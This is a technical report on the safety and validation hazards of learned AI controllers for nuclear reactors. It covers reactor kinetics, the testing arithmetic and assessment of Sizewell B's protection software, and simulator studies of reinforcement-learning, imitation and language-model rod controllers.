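# Safety and security hazards of putting under-validated AI in real-time control of nuclear reactors

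## How a reactor is controlled, and what counts as too little validation

A nuclear reactor makes heat from a chain reaction that must be held at the intended level while the plant runs. In today's power plants, fairly simple automatic controllers and licensed operators share this work, and separate equipment can shut the reactor down if they fail. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a 2025 report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), dates research on artificial intelligence (AI) in the industry back several decades. Some engineers now propose controllers that learn their behaviour from data or simulation and then move control rods, pumps or valves in real time, meaning as fast as the reactor's power and temperatures change. The hazard is giving a controller that authority before there is enough evidence that it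 acts safely. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how quickly the reactor's physics allows things to go wrong.

### How fast a reactor can change

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits into two lighter fragments and releases energy, along with two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei, and the rest escape or are absorbed by other materials. If each fission leads on average to exactly one more, power holds steady. Reactivity, written ρ, measures the departure from that balance. Power rises when ρ is positive and falls when it is negative. Control rods contain strong neutron absorbers such as boron, so pushing them into the core lowers reactivity and pulling them out raises it. Pumps and valves also affect reactivity, because they change the temperature and density of the cooling water, which influence how many neutrons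 cause another fission.

People can control a reactor only because a small share of its neutrons arrive late. Most neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear at the instant of fission. In a water-cooled reactor, each one causes another fission or is lost within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If all neutrons were prompt, a reactivity of 0.001 would multiply the power about 20,000 times in one second. But about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission come from the radioactive decay of certain fission fragments, called precursors, which takes from a fraction of a second to a minute or more. This share is the delayed neutron fraction, β = 0.0065. As long as reactivity stays below β, the chain reaction cannot grow on prompt neutrons alone, so the delayed ones limit how fast it grows.

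Engineers express the pace as the reactor period T, the time in which power grows by a factor of about 2.7 (the number e). A simple estimate lumps all the precursors into one group with a decay constant λ = 0.08 per second and follows two quantities, the neutron population n and the stock of precursors C:

dn/dt = [(ρ − β)/Λ] n + λC

dC/dt = (β/Λ) n − λC

Here Λ is the time from one prompt generation to the next. Because it is so short, n settles almost at once to whatever level the precursors can support, and one can treat the left side of the first equation as zero. That gives n = λΛC/(β − ρ). Substituting this into the second equation leaves dC/dt = λρC/(β − ρ), so the precursors, and the power with them, grow exponentially with period

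T = (β − ρ)/(λρ).

For a reactivity of 0.001, the period is 0.0055 divided by 0.00008, or about 69 seconds, and power doubles every 48 seconds. For 0.003, it is 0.0035 divided by 0.00024, or about 15 seconds, and power doubles every 10 seconds. Tripling the reactivity has cut the period almost fivefold. At ρ = β, the numerator reaches zero and the delayed neutrons no longer slow the rise in power. The true period is then a fraction of a second, and it shrinks to milliseconds if reactivity rises much further. Neither an operator nor a rod drive can respond that quickly.

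This rough estimate understates how fast power rises. Real precursors fall into about six groups, and the short-lived ones have more influence on the period as reactivity rises. Solving the same equations with standard six-group data for uranium-235 gives about 55 seconds at a reactivity of 0.001 and about 7 seconds at 0.003, so the one-group figure at 0.003 is about twice as long as it should be. The formula also omits the initial jump in power. If the reactivity is added all at once, power rises by a factor of β/(β − ρ) in roughly the first second, an increase of 18 per cent at 0.001 and 86 per cent at 0.003. β also falls as plutonium builds up in the fuel, because plutonium yields fewer delayed neutrons. With β at 0.005 late in a fuel cycle, the one-group period at a reactivity of 0.003 falls from 15 seconds to 8.

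In most designs, rising temperature counteracts a rise in power. Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons without fission, and hotter water is less dense and slows neutrons less effectively, which makes fission less likely in a typical water-cooled reactor. Both effects reduce reactivity as power rises, so power tends to level off rather than climb indefinitely as it does in the formula, which holds ρ fixed. The strength of this feedback depends on the design, the power level and the age of the fuel, and in some designs and operating states part of it increases reactivity instead. The formula also treats the core as a single point, but in a large core one region can overheat while the total power looks normal.

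A learned controller that performs well on a model of fresh fuel at full power will later have to run a core with a different delayed neutron fraction (β) and different reactivity feedback. Good results in the first state are only indirect evidence of how the controller will perform in the second.

### Control, protection and the operator

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a conference paper from the Halden research project in Norway, Bye (2026) describes plant control as a set of nested loops. The innermost is the control system, which keeps power, temperature, flow and water levels at their targets in normal operation. It usually relies on PID controllers, which use a one-line formula to compute a command from the present error, the error accumulated over time and the rate at which the error is changing.

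Bye puts the safety loop, or protection system, around it. This separate equipment compares measured values with fixed limits and orders a trip (a rapid shutdown) when a value passes its limit. In many designs, a trip lets the control rods drop into the core. The trip is the protection system's only action, and the list of conditions for ordering one is short. Engineers keep the system simple so that they can analyse it nearly completely. Bye lists diversity of equipment, analogue backup and formal methods (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification) as the traditional ways to secure it. The industry hesitated to use even ordinary digital electronics here, and Bye concludes that this part of the plant does not seem ready for AI.

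Human operators are also part of the control loop. They start the plant up, change its power, follow procedures when alarms come in, and deal with whatever the designers failed to foresee. Bye expects operators to keep that last duty however much is automated, since some design assumptions always turn out to be false. But he doubts whether people who have only monitored for years will still be able to step in.

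A learned controller could in principle take over work from any of these. Most proposals aim at the control system, and they may go beyond automation as nuclear regulators define it. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC), defines automation as a system acting on a specific task by rules set in advance, and gives the protection system as an example. It defines autonomy as the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before the system went into service.

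This distinction is slightly less sharp for neural networks. Once training ends and a network's weights are fixed, it gives the same output for the same input, and Bye accepts that to some extent it can count as ordinary deterministic software. (He does not extend this to large language models, which can produce confident falsehoods.) But engineers may still not foresee what a fixed network will do. They can read a PID controller's rule to learn how it will act in an odd situation. A trained network has no such rule to read, so they have to think of the situation first and then run the network in it or in one close to it.

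### Enough evidence for which job

In systems engineering, verification checks whether a system matches its specification, while validation provides evidence that the system does what its role requires under the conditions it will face. A controller can pass verification and fail validation if the specification left out, say, a stuck valve. The gap between the two can be wide for learned controllers, because their specification is often little more than a numerical score to maximise in a simulator, and a high score shows only that training succeeded.

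A system is under-validated if it lacks evidence that it is reliable enough for its assigned role, or across the range of conditions it will face. An under-validated controller may be excellent, and a plant that installs it may run for years without trouble, but the owner had no good grounds for expecting this. A controller can be called validated only for a particular role and range of conditions.

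A test record that may be adequate for a learned model that advises operators can fall far short if the same model controls the rods directly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model reads plant data and proposes rod movements, and that one proposal in 200 is wrong. If it makes ten proposals a day, a wrong one appears about every twenty days, and an operator has several minutes to compare each proposal with the instruments and the procedure. The model may be useful if the operator's checks are good. If it is instead connected to the rod drives and issues a command every second, it issues 86,400 commands a day, and at the same error rate more than 400 of them are wrong. Many would do no harm, because the next command corrects them. But a learned model's errors tend to cluster, because the plant condition that produced a wrong command usually still holds a second later and produces the same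 wrong command again.

Bye says that, as a general principle, one first establishes what a system will be used for, and that use then determines the requirements, whatever technology is inside. He says AI developers may be pleased with correct answers 94 per cent of the time, whereas nuclear process control deals in failure rates of around one in a million. The comparison is loose because a share of correct answers and a failure rate are different quantities, and he gives no unit for the second, but the gap is too large for any choice of unit to close.

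The three regulators, who group AI uses by autonomy and consequence, emphasize how much time there is to check an AI's output. When people can check it before anything acts on it, they have a chance to catch mistakes. In real-time control, a check may be technically possible but too slow, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage. The regulators also warn that operators may come to assume an advisory AI is always correct and stop checking it. The model then in effect controls the rods, with a person passing on its commands. Adequate validation of an advisory AI therefore has to cover the operators as well as the model.

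The sources differ somewhat on whether testing could supply the missing evidence for direct control. Bye describes a machine-learning controller from the chemical industry that regulated the level in a tank where a PID controller could not be used, and that worked perfectly after training. He thinks a similar device might be trusted in a nuclear plant if it had only a few inputs and a narrow range of outputs, was tested for exactly that use, and had backup systems to handle the consequences of failure. The regulators are much less hopeful about AI in general. They write that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety, and that no method yet exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component.

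The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because how thoroughly a controller can be tested depends heavily on its number of inputs. A controller that reads only a level and a flow, each divided into 100 steps, has 10,000 input combinations, and a computer can try every one. With twenty inputs divided the same way, there are 10^40 combinations, and no test programme could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Controllers that also use the plant's recent history are even harder to test. "AI" therefore includes some devices that an engineer could test almost exhaustively and many that nobody could. Reactor power control has dozens of relevant measurements, so it looks much more like the second kind unless designers deliberately limit the inputs.

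Validation evidence can also go out of date. The regulators point out that plant data drift away from the training data, and that when a system keeps adapting in service, earlier confirmation of its performance can quickly become obsolete. An adequately validated controller may therefore become under-validated within months, even if nobody decides to change it.

### What a bad controller does when protection works

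Engineers can consider experimental controllers at all because the reactor has a protection system. If a learned controller pulls the rods out too far, the protection system trips the reactor when power passes the limit, and the plant loses a day's output. But the protection system can fail, as any equipment can, so it can't be relied on to catch every mistake.

A demand is an event that requires the protection system to act, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system does not act when one occurs. The standard calculation multiplies that probability by the yearly frequency of demands to give the yearly frequency of unprotected events, in which the plant should have tripped but did not.

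If the protection system's probability of failure on demand is 0.0001, and a plant with a good conventional controller might see 0.5 demands a year, multiplying the two gives 0.00005 unprotected events a year, or one in 20,000 years. With a controller that causes 10 demands a year, the rate is 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years. The risk of an unprotected event is twenty times as high, even though the protection system is just as reliable as before. An unprotected event does not necessarily lead to a release of radiation, because plants have further defences, but those defences would have to compensate for the twentyfold increase.

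The regulators give an example of an AI that controls nothing but analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends dropping some of the work. The turbine then trips more often, and each turbine trip leads to a reactor trip, so the protection system faces more demands. The tool's owner had probably classed it as harmless. The regulators call it a key safety principle that protection systems should not come under undue stress.

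Successful trips also have drawbacks. The fuel keeps producing heat by radioactive decay after shutdown, initially at about 6 per cent of full power, so pumps and cooling systems must remove that heat after every trip. Rapid temperature changes strain metal. A controller can cause slow damage without passing a limit, for instance by moving the rods back and forth all day and wearing out their drives.

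Nobody can yet put a credible failure probability on a complex AI component. But if a reactor has working, independent protection, much of the safety case can rest on how many demands the controller places on that protection, which a plant can count. To support a claim of fewer than 0.5 demands a year with 95 per cent confidence, the reactor has to run for about six years without a single one. The controller has to be in charge for all of that time, unless simulation or other evidence can replace part of it.

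The multiplication is valid only if demands and failures of protection are independent. The 0.0001 should be the chance of failure given that this particular demand has occurred, and for some demands that chance is much higher. Suppose the controller and the protection system measure reactor power with the same detector, and it begins to read low. The controller receives a figure below its target and withdraws the rods, so real power climbs. The protection system receives the same low figure, which is well inside the limit, and does nothing. One fault has both caused the demand and disabled the response, so the probability of failure on demand for this event is close to 1.

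Engineers call one fault that disables several supposedly independent systems at once a common-cause failure. If such a fault happens once a century, it adds 0.01 unprotected events a year. The product calculated earlier was 0.00005, so the total would be about two hundred times larger, and making the rest of the protection system ten times more reliable would barely change it. This is why plants use several detectors with a vote among them, and why designers who let the control system use a signal from the protection system add isolating devices and spare channels.

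A learned controller and the protection system can have a weakness in common even if they share no wire or sensor. Engineers may use one simulator both to train the controller and to choose the limits at which protection acts, so an error in that simulator affects both systems. Engineers also establish the 0.0001 figure for the kinds of demand they expect from known equipment faults and operator errors. A controller that fails in an unfamiliar way, perhaps by driving several components at once into a combination that no analyst listed, may produce demands for which nobody has tested the protection. The regulators also note that if many plants install the same AI system, they share its faults. Several reactors could then trip in the same hour after the same software update, which would also disrupt the electricity grid. Bye asks whether there will be common-cause failures "that we don't think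 about now", but does not answer the question.

The calculation is therefore a reason to base safety on something other than the AI. Bye mentions a proposal by R. Winther on whether a plant can use AI safely even if the AI itself is not safe. Bye's own answer is yes, provided that designers confine the AI and rest the safety claim on conventional equipment running in parallel. This works only if the conventional equipment is actually independent, including its sensors and the models behind its limits.

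### AI in nuclear plants in late 2026

Most of the AI now entering nuclear power plants is not used to control reactors. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which reports that nearly all 94 reactors in the United States have been offered AI tools this year and most have accepted. One of these tools, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) from the California company Atomic Canyon, became available to the fleet in August. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) lists Constellation Energy, which owns the country's largest nuclear fleet, among its users. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes one part of NIVA that answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and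 another that deals with operating experience. A second company, Nuclearn, sells similar products and claims more than 65 American partners. *Spectrum* stresses that both firms' language models are under human oversight and kept well away from plant operations.

That description may already need a qualification. In July Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor data with work history and procedures to help staff diagnose faults and manage alarms in real time. The company says it is live at several plants. Equipment AI gives advice and does not operate any equipment. But Bye counts alarm filtering for operators as a use inside the control loop, and warns that the regulatory character of a search tool for engineers changes once it gives online advice to a control room. On that view, it matters a great deal who reads Equipment AI's diagnoses and how soon they act on them.

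It is harder to establish whether any power reactor in the world runs with a learned controller in closed loop, meaning that the controller's commands go straight to the equipment. *Spectrum*'s assurance covers only two American products. In 2024 the three regulators saw limited experience with AI in nuclear safety and security applications but much research, and a year later the IAEA still described gaps to close before AI could move from research to operational use. But work on closed-loop control is under way. A test of AI power control took place at a research reactor at Purdue University in 2026, and POWER (2026), a trade magazine, reported in February that Idaho National Laboratory had brought in the chip maker Nvidia for PROMETHEUS, a planned demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI.

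The most sweeping plan is China's "AI for ADANES" road map, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Modern Physics presented in July 2026. ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, is the Academy's concept for a subcritical reactor, meaning that the chain reaction would die away without a steady supply of neutrons from a particle accelerator. *China unveils AI road map to advance intelligent nuclear energy systems* (Zhang, 2026) reports that this changes the usual safety logic and brings new difficulties in coupling the parts and keeping the system stable over long periods. A runaway of the kind calculated above is much harder to reach if reactivity stays well below zero, but the reactor's power follows the accelerator beam, so any system that controls the beam also controls the power.

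*我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发* (孙 and 郑, 2026), a China News Service dispatch based on information from the Institute, reports that the road map would build AI into design, commissioning, operation and maintenance, in five layers that include a physics-based world model, coordinated software agents and continual learning. According to the dispatch, combining data, physical models and expert experience resolves the conflict between AI as an uncontrollable black box and an industry with no tolerance for safety failures. The dispatch reports no test results to support this large claim. Continual learning is the hardest of these features to validate because, as the regulators noted, the evidence for a system goes out of date as the system changes. The Institute expects to proceed in stages, from proof of principle through engineering tests and demonstration to wider industrial use. CiADS, the facility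 meant for the engineering tests, is still under construction.

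## The evidence that Sizewell B's protection software had to provide

Nuclear regulators have had a similar argument before, over ordinary software. In the late 1980s, the builders of Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, planned to trip it automatically using Britain's first software-based reactor protection system. The system differs greatly from a learned controller, because it protects the reactor rather than controlling it and because people wrote its program line by line. But much of the argument was about how far testing can support a claimed failure probability, and that arithmetic is the same however the system works internally.

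### Two systems, one without software

Sizewell B has two protection systems. In Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the minister Michael Spicer said that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a non-computerised secondary system against the "less unlikely faults". The plant therefore relies on the computer-based system alone to protect against the rarest faults.

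The primary system does much more than compare readings with limits. Wilson's personal slides, *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*, list some of its inputs and calculations, including neutron levels from start-up to full power, the heat produced per metre of fuel rod, the margin before steam starts to insulate the fuel from the water, and the alignment of the control rods. Four channels work these out separately, and two must agree before the system acts. The vote protects against a dead sensor or a burnt-out circuit board, but not against a programming error, because all four channels run identical software. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, report that common-cause failures, not random breakdowns, limit the reliability claimed for both systems.

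The figures for that reliability come from a study group of the government's nuclear safety advisers. Two officials of the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the regulator, served on the group as observer and technical secretary. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) gives the required probability of failure on demand as 0.001 for the computer system and 0.0001 for its hardwired backup, which therefore had to be ten times as reliable.

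In 1991 the inspectorate judged that a protection program could be credited with a failure probability just under 0.0001 if it met every one of a demanding set of requirements, but that nobody could practicably demonstrate 0.00001. For Sizewell B it finally accepted a more modest claim of 0.001. A general reason for such caution, according to Littlewood and colleagues, is that any shortfall against the requirements weakens the claim, so the inspectorate wanted evidence aimed at a better figure than the plant needed.

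The second system made the primary system's modest reliability tolerable. If a common fault occurs once a year and the two systems fail independently, the probability that both miss it is 0.001 (primary) × 0.0001 (second), which means one unprotected event in ten million years on average. The rate is the same for a fault that occurs once in 10,000 years and has only the primary system to stop it.

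Multiplying the two figures is defensible only because one system has no software. Littlewood and colleagues refuse to do it for two programs, even if separate teams write them. Experiments suggested that a second program improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Engineers can be confident that a very simple wired circuit is free of whole classes of design fault. The study group valued such a backup for this simplicity, without assuming statistical independence.

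### What the assessors examined

The inspectorate had no way to calculate a failure probability from the code, so it developed a "special case procedure", which two of its inspectors describe in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992). In Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the minister Heathcoat-Amory listed the procedure's main requirements as excellence of production, independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing. According to Hansard (1990), engineers were by then testing a prototype, but the inspectorate would not let the owner load fuel until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system.

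The supplier's working methods provided the evidence of good production. Its programmers wrote most of the code in PL/M-86, an Intel language, under rules that banned practices known to cause errors. The program also checked itself as it ran, for example by confirming that each input was within its expected range.

Nuclear Electric, the utility buying the system, then spent about as much effort assessing it as the supplier had spent developing it. Part of this was static analysis, in which analysts study a program without running it. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, cites the manual for MALPAS, one of the main British tools for static analysis. Such tools help analysts work out what each piece of code computes and compare it with the specification. But analysts may first have to translate the code into a form the tool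 accepts, which is slow and can introduce errors. Ward also cites work by two Nuclear Electric engineers on showing that the program in the memory chips matched the source code. This check matters because the software that converts source code into the final program can also introduce errors.

In addition to the reading, testers ran dynamic tests, feeding simulated plant signals into the system and checking its response. Each test took about five minutes. Based on all this evidence, the assessors, including the inspectorate, agreed that the software was good enough for a claim of 0.001. Littlewood and colleagues call the exercise very expensive for such a modest level of integrity.

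While the assessment was still running, the British Computer Society objected in an open letter, reported in Wilkie (1993), *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*. Its experts found it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines, and they saw gaps in the demonstration that the program matched its specification. They wanted Nuclear Electric to upgrade the hardwired system. Roy White, the company's control and instrumentation manager at Sizewell, answered that the safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. In Hansard (1993), the minister Tim Eggar reported that the inspectorate found it was already addressing every point in the letter, and that Nuclear Electric saw no need for changes.

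White's answer to the concern about the program's length was fair, since a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 allows for some faults in the code. The gaps between the program and its specification are harder to dismiss, because a large part of the evidence for the claimed rate was that the program matched its specification.

### How many failure-free tests a claim requires

A second group of critics accepted the figure of 0.001 but wanted more confidence in it. They argued for testing the software on a random sample of simulated demands that resembled real ones, which would measure its probability of failure directly.

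Suppose the system fails on a fraction p of demands, and that one demand has no influence on the next. The chance that it handles n demands in a row is (1 − p)^n. The testers choose n so that a clean run would be very unlikely, with a probability of only α, if p were as bad as the limit they want to rule out. Setting (1 − p)^n = α and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(α)/ln(1 − p).

For 99 per cent confidence, α is 0.01 and its natural logarithm is −4.605. Ruling out a failure probability of 0.001 takes 4,603 tests without a failure, and ruling out 0.0001 takes 46,050. Littlewood and colleagues round these to 4,600 and 46,000. For small p the formula is very nearly 4.6/p, so claiming a failure probability ten times lower requires about ten times as many tests.

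The 99 per cent figure means that a system which fails once in 1,000 demands, or more often, would have at most a 1 per cent chance of passing all 4,603 tests. It is not the probability that this system is good enough, which also depends on what there was good reason to believe about it before testing.

At five minutes each, 4,603 tests would occupy one test rig for 16 days, and 46,050 would occupy it for 160 days. Testing to support a claim of 0.00001 would take more than four years. Machine time was therefore not a major obstacle at the level the inspectorate accepted. The study group considered it harder to make the simulator produce each class of demand as often as the real plant would, and to judge every test result correctly.

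The study group found no objective basis for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary. British practice seems to have moved towards the critics' position since then. EDF Energy's *PCSR*, a safety report for the UK EPR reactor type chosen for Hinkley Point C, includes statistical testing in its case for the software.

A controller acts all the time, so engineers state its reliability as a rate of failure over time instead of a probability per demand. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of running for a time T without one is e^(−rate × T). Setting this equal to α gives

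T = −ln(α)/rate.

The six years in the earlier example of trips came from dividing −ln(0.05), which is 3.0, by 0.5 demands a year. Stricter targets soon take too long to demonstrate this way. To show with 99 per cent confidence that a controller fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, it would have to run for 4.6 million hours, or about 525 years. American aircraft makers have a target of one in a billion hours for design errors. Littlewood and colleagues found that the makers justify this target at first by good engineering practice, and put numbers to it only after a large fleet has flown for years.

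### Where a learned controller breaks the assumptions

Both formulas assume that the tests resemble real use. If they don't, running more tests doesn't help. Suppose the simulator never produces one in a hundred of the demands that occur in real use, and the software fails on half of those. Its true failure probability is then at least 0.005, five times the limit, even after a million clean tests. Littlewood and colleagues thought that engineers had a good understanding of which demands a reactor protection system could face and how often each would occur. They still warned about conditions that nobody had designed for, citing the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed because its software came from Ariane 4 and wasn't designed for the new launch conditions.

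The assumption is much weaker for a learned controller, because its own commands affect the conditions it faces next. If it tends to withdraw the rods a little early, it may take the reactor into states that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the conditions on which its developers trained and tested it. Its next command is then less trustworthy than the last. A conventional controller also affects its own inputs, but engineers can often calculate from its equation how far they will stray. If developers test a learned controller in the same simulator they trained it in, as happens in some of the simulator studies, it may have learned to rely on an error in the simulator that more tests there will never expose.

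The formulas also assume independent tests. The Sizewell B tests could come close to this, since each ran a separate simulated event. A controller that issues a command every second could issue 46,050 commands without failure in under 13 hours. If the plant hardly changed during those hours, the controller solved nearly the same problem over and over, so the run is not good evidence that its failure probability is below 0.0001. Counting each change of power as one test would be fairer, but a plant that changed power twice a day would need more than six years to collect 4,603 of them. Conventional controllers face this difficulty too, since it comes from continuous operation and has little to do with training.

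Finally, the software has to stay the same. If a test fails and the programmers correct the fault, they have a new program and the count returns to zero. Darlington, a Canadian nuclear plant with software in its protection systems, had a similar problem after commissioning. Littlewood and colleagues report that nobody could sanction changes to the software, because showing that a change would not reduce reliability was judged infeasible. This was a serious cost over the life of the plant. At Sizewell B the difficulty was getting the software accepted in the first place, and the study group wanted future safety cases to withstand the changes that a long-lived plant is bound to need.

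A network with fixed weights meets this condition as well as any program does. But its owner will probably want to retrain it as the fuel ages and equipment wears, and retraining is harder to assess than a correction to ordinary code. A programmer who changes one module can argue that the others are unaffected and don't need new tests. Retraining usually changes most of the weights at once, so no part of the network can be exempted in this way. A controller that keeps learning in service can never complete a valid test run, because its weights keep changing.

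### Can anyone quantify the failure probability of an AI component?

In 2024 CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC concluded that, without any method for this, it is difficult to trust an AI component with a function at any level of integrity. That need not rule out AI in control, because ONR's predecessor, the nuclear inspectorate, took almost the same position on ordinary software in the 1990s and still accepted Sizewell B's software. Littlewood and colleagues record in an appendix the inspectorate's view that analysis could not show that a software-based design met its reliability target, and that no testing method was yet proven enough to establish the figure either. The problem is still not fully solved for conventional software. A research report for ONR notes a lack of guidance on realistic software failure figures for plant risk models, which means software failures can artificially dominate the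 results.

Sizewell B's protection software was accepted despite a missing number, so a missing number is not a sufficient reason by itself to keep AI out of a control room. The larger obstacle is that much of the other evidence has no counterpart for a trained network. A specification for protection software might require a trip when pressure falls below a stated value in two channels. An analyst can find the lines of code that do this and show that they work for every pressure, including those nobody tested. A trained network has no such lines, because every weight contributes a little to many behaviours. Analysts can sometimes prove a single property of a small network, such as that it never withdraws rods above a certain power, but the proof covers only that property.

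In 1998 the study group advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems, because their behaviour can be unpredictable and people cannot readily validate their recommendations. It made this judgement in a single paragraph, without an experiment to support it, and neural networks have changed greatly since. But the three regulators gave much the same reason in 2024, when they wrote that it is not currently feasible to trace how an AI system's output relates to its inputs.

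Their statement about failure probability looks too strong if they mean that no figure can be estimated. The formula for n is the same whatever is being tested. If a network has fixed weights and a narrow job, and testers can draw fresh demands at random from a realistic set, 4,603 tests without a failure support a claimed failure probability of 0.001 for the network just as they would for a program. Running that many tests may also become easier. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes a way to estimate reliability by running software on simulated hardware, which could allow huge numbers of tests at once.

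It remains doubtful whether a figure from the test set holds in the plant. Reading conventional code gives some independent support for the figure, because an analyst can see which rule will apply to an input that no test included. For a network, the tests are almost the only evidence, so any mismatch between simulator and reactor becomes an error in the claim. On this narrower interpretation, the regulators are right about most proposals for reactor control, but may be wrong about a small, fixed network with few inputs.

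Like Bye, they look to conventional equipment around the AI to provide the integrity the AI lacks. Sizewell B's hardwired system did a similar job for software, and British practice still follows this approach. The Office for Nuclear Regulation recorded that the safety case for the UK EPR changed to add a backup system, and it treated hardwired, diverse protection as current good practice when it assessed the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor.

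The inspectorate's principles for control systems, rather than those for protection systems, probably suit a learned controller best. Under these principles, the owner had to assume that the controller's outputs would fail in the worst possible way, including unstable behaviour, and show that the protection system could handle the failure. Analysts can do this without understanding how a learned controller works if they know which equipment it can move and how fast. But the owner also had to show that such failures would not be too frequent, and measuring their frequency can take years of operation without a failure or any retraining.

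## Learned controllers tested in reactor simulators

Measuring how often a controller fails can take years in a reactor but only hours in a simulator. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) ran each of several learned controllers through 1,000 simulated 48-hour periods. That is about five and a half years of operation per controller, and at roughly 20 seconds per period it takes less than six hours of computing. Much of the evidence for learned reactor controllers comes from tests like these. The strength of that evidence depends on what the developers counted as success and on how closely the simulator resembles a reactor.

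### How a controller learns to follow demand

The usual task is load-following, changing a plant's power to match the demand for electricity. An operator can lower a pressurised water reactor to 60 per cent power for the night by inserting control rods or adding boron to the cooling water, but the core does not settle at the new level. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons even more strongly than boron does. At steady full power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. After the drop, fewer neutrons are available to destroy it, while the iodine already in the core keeps decaying, so xenon builds up for hours and lowers reactivity before it declines again. It can also build up unevenly between the top and bottom of the core. A controller therefore has to keep adjusting the rods or boron all night.

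In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error. In *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, Ibrahim and Lim (2025) used it to train a controller for the steam valve of a plant's turbine. Every 0.05 seconds of simulated time, a neural network receives measurements such as electrical power, temperatures and grid frequency, and outputs a valve position. The simulator then computes what happens next and returns a reward, a number that is higher for better results. The reward falls with the square of the frequency error and, at much smaller weights, with valve movement. A run without a safety violation adds 5 to the reward, and any violation subtracts 10.

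A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from each action. Leaving aside a bonus for trying varied actions, it learns a value Q that satisfies

Q = r + γQ′

where r is the immediate reward, Q′ is the value of the next action in the next state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The first network then shifts towards actions with a higher Q, while some randomness in its choices keeps it trying alternatives. Ibrahim and Lim ran 15 million steps, almost nine days of simulated operation. Early in training many of the actions are bad ones, which is why nobody proposes to do this on a working reactor.

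A learned controller can avoid trial and error by imitating a controller that already works. Beja-Battais and his co-authors, of Université Paris-Saclay and the reactor builder Framatome, copied a conventional optimiser. The optimiser uses equations of the core to plan the flow of boron or clean water over the next 30 minutes, carries out the start of the plan, and then plans again. It is designed to hold the axial offset, the difference in power between the top and bottom halves of the core as a share of the total, near a target, with a strict limit of 5 percentage points either side.

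They recorded the optimiser's decisions in 260 simulated runs, which gave about 80,000 examples, and trained networks to produce the same flows from the same inputs. A network's small errors can take the plant into states the optimiser never visited, for which there are no examples. So they also let each network run the simulated plant, recorded what the optimiser would have done in the states it reached, and retrained it with 100 extra runs.

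A network can also be trained to copy a controller much simpler than an optimiser. In *Training and Testing Machine Learning Algorithms for VSLLIM Reactor Controller*, El-Genk, Schriener and Shaheen (2024) set out to train a network on simulated start-ups of a small sodium-cooled reactor to do the job of an ordinary programmable rod controller. Above 100 kilowatts that controller moves the rods at no more than 0.5 millimetres a second, and it stops withdrawing them when reactivity passes a calculated bound. A network that has only learned to reproduce the controller's outputs stays within this bound only to the extent that it copies them accurately.

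### What 2,000 simulated runs establish

The largest published test of rod control among these studies uses a language model. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a model with 360 million parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than a commercial chatbot has, to write rod commands as strings of numbers. They simulated a pressurised water reactor in KOMODO, an open-source program that calculates how neutrons spread through the core and how temperatures respond. The reactor has two banks, or groups of control rods that move together. Every run in the main experiment starts with bank 1 fully withdrawn, at step 180, and bank 2 partly inserted, at step 100. Given the current power and a target, the model writes a position, a start time and a speed for each bank.

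In the first stage of training, the model learned from rod commands alone which combinations of numbers make a valid command. In the second, it learned which commands go with which changes in power. When Lee and colleagues left out the first stage, only 0.3 per cent of runs ended within 5 per cent of the target. They trained separate versions on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated scenarios and tested each in 2,000 new runs.

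| Training scenarios | Within 1% of target power | Within 5% | Runs that missed by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 0 |

More data brings large and consistent gains. The largest version had an average error of 0.61 per cent after six hours of training on a single consumer graphics card. The paper overstates its results, though, when it puts this version's worst error at under 2 per cent. If 97.4 per cent of 2,000 runs ended within 5 per cent of the target, more than 50 runs missed it by more than 5 per cent.

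The tests were also easier than the paper's term "closed-loop" suggests. KOMODO takes one command at the start of a run and returns only the final power. The model gets no measurements during the run, so it cannot correct a mistake. A run would count as a success even if power rose far past the target before coming back to it.

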